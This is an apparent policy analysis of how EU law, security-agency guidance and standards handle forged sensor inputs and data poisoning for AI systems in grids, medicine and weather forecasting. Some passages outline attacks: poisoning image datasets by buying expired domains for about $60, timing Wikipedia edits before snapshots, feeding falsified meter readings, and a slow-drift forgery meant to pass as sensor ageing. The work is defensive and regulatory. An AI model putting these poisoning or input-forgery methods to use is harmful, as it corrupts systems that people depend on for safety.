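The EU AI Act puts its main duties on providers, who develop "high-risk" AI systems, and deployers, who use them. When a grid operator buys software to watch its network, the software company is the provider and the operator is the deployer. The Act has no separate role for whoever runs the sensors.

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists eight sensitive areas of use, including critical infrastructure. Annex I lists EU product laws, including the Medical Device Regulation. The Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems* explains that a system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Most diagnostic software meets this test because EU device law usually requires an outside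 assessment for it.

The infrastructure entry covers safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, water and heating, in road traffic and in critical digital infrastructure. The Commission published draft guidelines on it in 2026. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the guidelines also require that the deployer be a "critical entity", a company that its government has designated under a separate directive. Two neighbouring power companies could therefore run the same software under different rules if only one is designated. The operator doesn't have to tell its supplier that it has been designated and can instead require high-risk compliance in the purchase contract.

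The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* show how narrow the entry is. An AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network is high-risk, as is software that looks for anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load, stability or shutdowns. Software that forecasts electricity demand is not high-risk, and neither is software that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes, although the Commission accepts that errors in the imbalance software can affect grid stability. In the simulated attack on a network recovering from a blackout, altered weather values misled this kind of demand forecast.

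Another example outside the entry is software that detects anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check. This is hard to tell apart from the high-risk anomaly detector, since both help people make decisions. A provider might be able to avoid the duties by describing its product's purpose more modestly.

This boundary may still change. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 June 2026, and the EU adopted amendments to the Act on 8 July. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), AI used solely for non-safety aspects of things like performance optimisation is not a safety component, but a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is one. The second rule could mean that some demand forecasts count as safety components after all.

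### Four articles and three false readings

Suppose a high-risk system monitors the power line with three meters, and an attacker again adds 2 megawatts to each reading. The system receives readings of 12.0, 12.1 and 11.9 megawatts and reports a flow of 12.0 megawatts.

Article 10 governs the data that providers use to train, validate and test a model. According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, providers must manage how they collect the data and where the data come from, and make the data sets as free of errors as possible. These rules help against a falsified training archive, although a written description of the data's origin would probably satisfy the rule on origin. Article 10 doesn't apply to the three meter readings because they are "input data", which the Act defines separately as the data on which a system bases its output.

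Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, which must record the input data that led to a match (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). For other high-risk systems, the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping*. A grid system could therefore log its estimate of 12.0 megawatts without keeping the three readings behind it. Article 12 also doesn't require a hash chain, which would reveal later edits to the log.

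Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Six months is a short time for an investigation like the one at Charles de Gaulle airport, which has already lasted longer.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the most relevant to this problem. It requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their behaviour "by exploiting system vulnerabilities". The European Commission's *Article 15* lists tampering with training data and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" among these attacks, and earlier examples illustrate both. The tiny changes that fooled GenCast fit the second description, and a provider of a high-risk system would have to consider such attacks.

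The three false meter readings fit less well, because the model makes no mistake in concluding from the numbers it received that the flow is 12.0 megawatts. A regulator could argue that an unauthenticated link is a vulnerability, which seems a fair reading of the text. The provider could reply that the link is outside its system, which begins where the readings arrive. Even if the regulator won, Article 15 would require measures against such attacks only "where appropriate" and would leave the choice of measure open. A provider might train the model on altered data instead of asking its customer to install cryptographic keys in the meters.

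Article 15 also calls for resilience to errors and faults in the system's surroundings, and suggests backups as one way to achieve it. This is a stronger reason to install a second thermometer than to sign the first one's readings.

Under Article 26, deployers must ensure that input data are "relevant and sufficiently representative", to the extent that they control the data (the European Commission's *Article 26*). The readings 12.0, 12.1 and 11.9 meet this standard because they come from the right line and look like those from an ordinary afternoon. A company that buys its weather data from an outside service may not control them, so it may have no duty to check them. Deployers must also suspend a system that they have reason to think is dangerous, but in this case nobody has noticed a problem that would give them such a reason.

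The operator and its supplier could therefore comply with all four articles, and the control room would still see 12.0 megawatts.

The Act could make authentication compulsory indirectly. Providers must write instructions for use, which can specify what input data the system needs, and Article 26 requires deployers to follow them. If the instructions called for authenticated readings, a deployer who used unauthenticated ones would be breaking the law. Providers have some reason to add this requirement, since it would help them show that they had dealt with the risk. But customers whose old meters cannot authenticate readings could then buy from a competitor whose software accepts unauthenticated ones.

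Article 25 might also apply. It requires a provider and its suppliers of tools, services or components to agree in writing on the information and help the provider needs. The 2026 amendments made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. It isn't clear whether a stream of measurements counts as a service. Suppliers who make services publicly available under a free and open-source licence are exempt, so suppliers of open weather data might be too.

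### Later dates and unfinished standards

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The amendments moved the date for Annex III systems, including those in the electricity grid, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for Annex I systems, including medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. High-risk systems that were already on the market and are intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Other existing systems stay exempt until their design changes significantly.

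According to the European Union, this exemption covers a whole model line. A provider that sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements. A power company could therefore buy an exempt anomaly detector in 2029.

The main reason for the delay was that the harmonised standards were late. The European standards bodies write these technical specifications at the Commission's request, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU wanted companies to have the standards before the requirements took effect. No harmonised standard for the four articles appears to have gained official status by early December 2026.

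The wording of the standards will matter because the Act is vague. A cybersecurity standard could specify when an "appropriate" measure means a message authentication code (MAC) or a signature on incoming readings, without an amendment to the law. The data standard is less likely to do this. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025), the head of the working group presents the group's subject as Article 10, which does not cover live inputs.

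In its 2021 proposal, the Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system priced at about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance. Together, these costs are between 5% and 9% of the price. Deployers would spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. A study for the Commission, led by the think tank CEPS, put the cost at €29,277 per system for a company with none of the required practices in place, including €2,763 for data and €10,733 for robustness and accuracy.

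These estimates cover work on the AI system, so they leave out the cost of equipping sensors with keys. Complying with a duty to authenticate inputs could cost far more than complying with the rest of the Act. The $1.5 million assumed earlier for protecting half the buses in a test network is several times the price of the average AI system.

### Weather forecasting and military use

In their white paper for ECMWF, Mahendran and colleagues argue that the Act doesn't specifically regulate weather forecasting because issuing weather warnings is the domain of sovereign states.

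Weather forecasting is not among the eight high-risk areas in Annex III of the EU AI Act. The nearest entry covers AI that dispatches emergency services or prioritizes emergency calls, and a flood forecast does neither.

The argument from sovereignty is much weaker. The Act has no general exemption for the work of sovereign states, and Annex III covers AI used by police forces and courts, which is at least as central to state power as issuing storm warnings. A more accurate explanation is that lawmakers did not put weather forecasting on the list. The Commission can propose additions, so this could change without any dispute over sovereignty.

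A weather model can also come under the Act because of how it is used. One of the Commission's high-risk examples is software that links live water levels to the management of locks for road traffic, for instance when there is a risk of flooding. If the software relied on an AI rain forecast, the provider would presumably have to consider false weather data as well. Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to AI in products covered by EU civil aviation law, but the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. Those rules could set similar requirements for any AI that advised controllers at Charles de Gaulle using the airport's thermometer.

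The Act's text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* excludes systems "in so far" as someone sells or uses them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells the same ship-detection model to a navy and a fisheries inspectorate can't rely on the exclusion for the inspectorate. Verfassungsblog notes that national security, which is excluded, is difficult to separate from public security, which is not. The exclusion clearly covers a ministry's own targeting software, so any duty to authenticate images has to come from defence rules.

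### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. This includes radiosondes and the data-acquisition unit that reads a platinum wire, but not the bare wire itself.

From 11 December 2027, manufacturers who sell these products in the EU must assess their security risks. Where the assessment shows this is relevant, they must protect the integrity of data the product stores or transmits, and make the product report corruption. They must also protect the product against unauthorised access and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Since 11 September 2026, they have also had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, within 24 hours of learning of them.

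This is the closest any general EU law comes to requiring authenticated measurements. A maker of weather-balloon radiosondes whose messages carry only a checksum will have to explain in its risk assessment why that is enough, which would be difficult now that a competitor sells authentication. EU product law normally applies to each unit separately, so radiosondes sold after the deadline should have to comply even if their design is older.

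The law still leaves several gaps. It doesn't require signatures, so a manufacturer can encrypt only the connection to the first server, leaving later recipients without evidence of the data's origin. The requirement also covers changes "not authorised by the user", meaning the product's owner, so it protects owners against outsiders but doesn't help a forecasting centre that suspects a station's owner of tampering. Equipment already in service is exempt unless someone modifies it substantially, so substations will keep unprotected meters for many years.

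The Commission estimated that the law would cost businesses and authorities up to about €29 billion, roughly 2% of the market's €1,485 billion turnover. It expected the law to reduce the cost of security incidents to companies by €180 billion to €290 billion a year. The €29 billion estimate covers all kinds of digital products, so it is little help in estimating the price of a secure thermometer.

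Under the 2026 amendments, a high-risk AI system covered by both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act satisfies the cybersecurity part of the AI Act's Article 15 if its maker demonstrates the required protection under the Cyber Resilience Act. This doesn't apply to medical devices, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes them.

### NIS2 and the operators

NIS2, Directive 2022/2555, applies to organisations rather than products. It covers medium-sized and large companies in sectors such as energy, health, transport and drinking water, as well as operators of certain ground stations for space services. They must manage the risks to their networks with appropriate and proportionate measures, taking account of cost. These include policies on cryptography, access control and supplier security. An essential entity that fails to comply can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover,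 whichever is higher.

Unlike the AI Act's rule on input data, NIS2 mentions authenticity. It defines network security as the ability to resist events that compromise the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data. A national authority could reasonably conclude that a grid operator who accepts unauthenticated substation readings has not managed this risk. But the directive leaves the decision to the operator and the authority, and many countries have been slow to put it into national law. The deadline was 17 October 2024, and in May 2025 the Commission was still pressing 19 of the 27 member states to do so.

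Operators must report a significant incident within 24 hours and submit a fuller notification within 72 hours. A forged message would count as a significant incident if its effects were serious enough. Heating a thermometer to raise its reading might not count, because the reading is still authentic and unaltered.

| Sector | AI Act | Cyber Resilience Act | NIS2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | High-risk if the AI is a safety component and the operator is a critical entity, from December 2027 | Covers new meters and relays that can connect to a network, from December 2027 | Covers medium-sized and large companies |
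| Medicine | High-risk if device law requires an outside assessment, from August 2028 | Excludes medical devices | Covers medium-sized and large health care providers |
| Defence | Excludes exclusively military use | Excludes products made exclusively for defence | Excludes public bodies that work in defence |
| Weather forecasting | Not on the list, but a use such as flood control can bring it in | Covers new stations, data loggers and radiosondes, from December 2027 | Not on the list, but a national service may count as central government |
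| Duty to authenticate live measurements | None stated | Protect the integrity of transmitted data where relevant, by any suitable method | Have a policy on cryptography and manage the risk |

### Ten practices from security agencies

The joint guidance on AI data security from May 2025 is more specific than the EU laws. The NSA and its partners wrote it for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including owners of critical infrastructure. Some of its ten recommended practices are more useful for live measurements than others.

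| Practice | Use for a live measurement |
|---|---|
| Use reliable sources and track provenance | Directly useful, since it covers data for operating AI as well as training it |
| Verify integrity in storage and transport | Useful if a forger cannot replace the hash |
| Sign data and later revisions | Useful in principle, but the advice concerns training data |
| Use trusted computing infrastructure | Protects processing after the reading arrives |
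| Classify data and control access | Makes it harder for an insider to change readings |
| Encrypt data | Keeps readings secret, and common protocols also reveal tampering |
| Store data securely | Protects archives |
| Use privacy-preserving techniques | Little use against forgery |
| Delete data securely | No use against forgery |
| Reassess risks regularly | May reveal an unprotected link |

The advice on signatures mentions training, fine-tuning and other processes that change a model's parameters. It recommends quantum-resistant signatures, which suit large data sets but are too long for weather balloon messages.

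Under the guidance for training archives, whoever collects a data set should publish a hash of each raw item, and users should discard any item that doesn't match. If the signed database fails its certificate check before a training run, the developer should stop and look for changes. The agencies take poisoning seriously because it can be cheap. Some public image collections consist of links to other websites, so a forger can buy expired domains and replace the pictures. An effective attack on one collection cost about $60.

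The agencies also describe an attack on Wikipedia that would apply to networks of private weather stations. Wikipedia publishes copies of its content at known times, so a vandal can make false edits just before a copy is made, and the copy will preserve them. One analysis estimated that an attacker could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. Someone could similarly upload false temperatures shortly before a weather network exports its archive. The agencies suggest varying the order of copying, or freezing edits until someone has reviewed them.

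Their advice on telling tampering from ordinary change is less reliable. They suggest that slow changes in data are more likely to be natural and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. The 5 °C jump at the Paris airport fits this rule. But a forger who adds 0.01 °C a day will raise a station's readings by 4 °C in 400 days, and the change will look like the drift of an ageing thermometer.

A regulator or an insurer can cite the ten practices as a standard after an attack, but companies are not legally required to follow them.

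### NIST and ISO documents

The guidance refers to several NIST publications for detail. The most useful for measurements is SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls, which include protecting the integrity of transmitted information cryptographically, authenticating devices before they connect, and restricting inputs to trusted sources. US federal agencies must select controls from the catalogue for all their systems except national security systems, whether or not the systems use AI. For systems where a breach would cause serious harm, the starting selection includes cryptographic protection in transit and device authentication, but not the restriction to trusted sources.

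This is the nearest American equivalent to a general duty, and it applies to the national weather service. But agencies may adapt the selection to their own risks, and the United States launched NOAA-21 without an authenticated downlink despite the catalogue. NIST's framework for managing AI risk is voluntary and describes how to organise the work, not how to authenticate a sensor.

International standards deal mainly with management and data quality. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and an outside auditor can certify that the organisation meets them. One of its controls is a process for recording the provenance of data over the life of an AI system. The auditor would check that the process exists, and a spreadsheet of data sources might be enough.

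The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers the quality of data for machine learning. It builds on an older standard, ISO/IEC 25012, which treats authenticity as part of credibility, the degree to which users regard data as true and believable. A company can score its data on such qualities without any cryptographic evidence. Users may well believe a forged reading, especially one within the normal range.

### China's rules for AI weather services

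In 2025, China's weather administration and internet regulator jointly issued measures specifically for AI weather services, which took effect on 1 June. The measures appear to focus on who may provide these services, whether providers obtain their data lawfully, and how they manage security. They don't appear to require a signature or MAC on observations.

China already allowed only the official weather service to issue public forecasts and severe weather warnings. This makes a false public warning from a private AI model easier to punish but does nothing about false data that enter the official service's own models. China also controls who may operate weather stations with foreign links. In 2023 its security ministry announced that inspectors had found hundreds of illegal stations, some of which were sending readings abroad in real time. The ministry's concern was secrecy, and a station's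 permit is not evidence that a particular message came from that station.

### Should a general AI law require authentication?

The argument for a general duty to authenticate data starts with the fact that voluntary adoption has failed. Authentication is optional for medical scanners and weather balloons, and buyers rarely seem to ask for it. Germany's electricity meters and the nuclear test-ban network use authentication because governments required it.

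A general law could also cover data that pass from one sector to another. Weather readings feed electricity forecasts, but an electricity regulator has no authority over weather stations, and the weather service has no duty to the electricity market. A rule that applied wherever an AI system used the data would cover both sectors.

An AI law puts duties on people who often can't carry them out. ECMWF, for example, can't make foreign governments sign their observations, and its forecasts would get worse if it had to reject unsigned ones. The AI Act reduces this difficulty by applying its input-data duty to deployers only when they control the data, but this also removes the duty in the cases where forgery is hardest to check.

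A law about AI is also an odd place to protect measurements, because people and non-AI software use them too. Pilots at Charles de Gaulle use the airport's temperature directly, and ECMWF's physics-based model uses the same observations as its AI model. If only the AI model's inputs needed authentication, a power company could avoid the requirement by going back to older software, without improving its meters.

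Sectors also differ in how much they can tolerate late or failed authentication. A circuit breaker can't wait for a delayed authentication key the way a weather forecaster can. A hospital should still show a scan that fails its signature check, but a missile system should probably reject an image that does. A general law would have to be flexible enough to cover all these cases, so it would end up with phrases like "where appropriate", as the AI Act does.

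The stronger case is for leaving the choice of method to sector rules and using the Cyber Resilience Act to ensure that new instruments can authenticate their data. The AI Act could then add a narrower duty for high-risk systems to record which inputs arrived with valid authentication, which failed the check and which had none. A software update could do most of this, and the duty would not force anyone to reject unsigned data. In the example with three meters, an investigator could see at once that all three readings were unauthenticated.

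Regulators could also use such a record to measure how much of a sector's data is unprotected, which almost nobody does now. The standards bodies could include the record in the logging standard they are already writing if the Commission asked them to. It would be easiest to add before providers build their logs for the December 2027 deadline.
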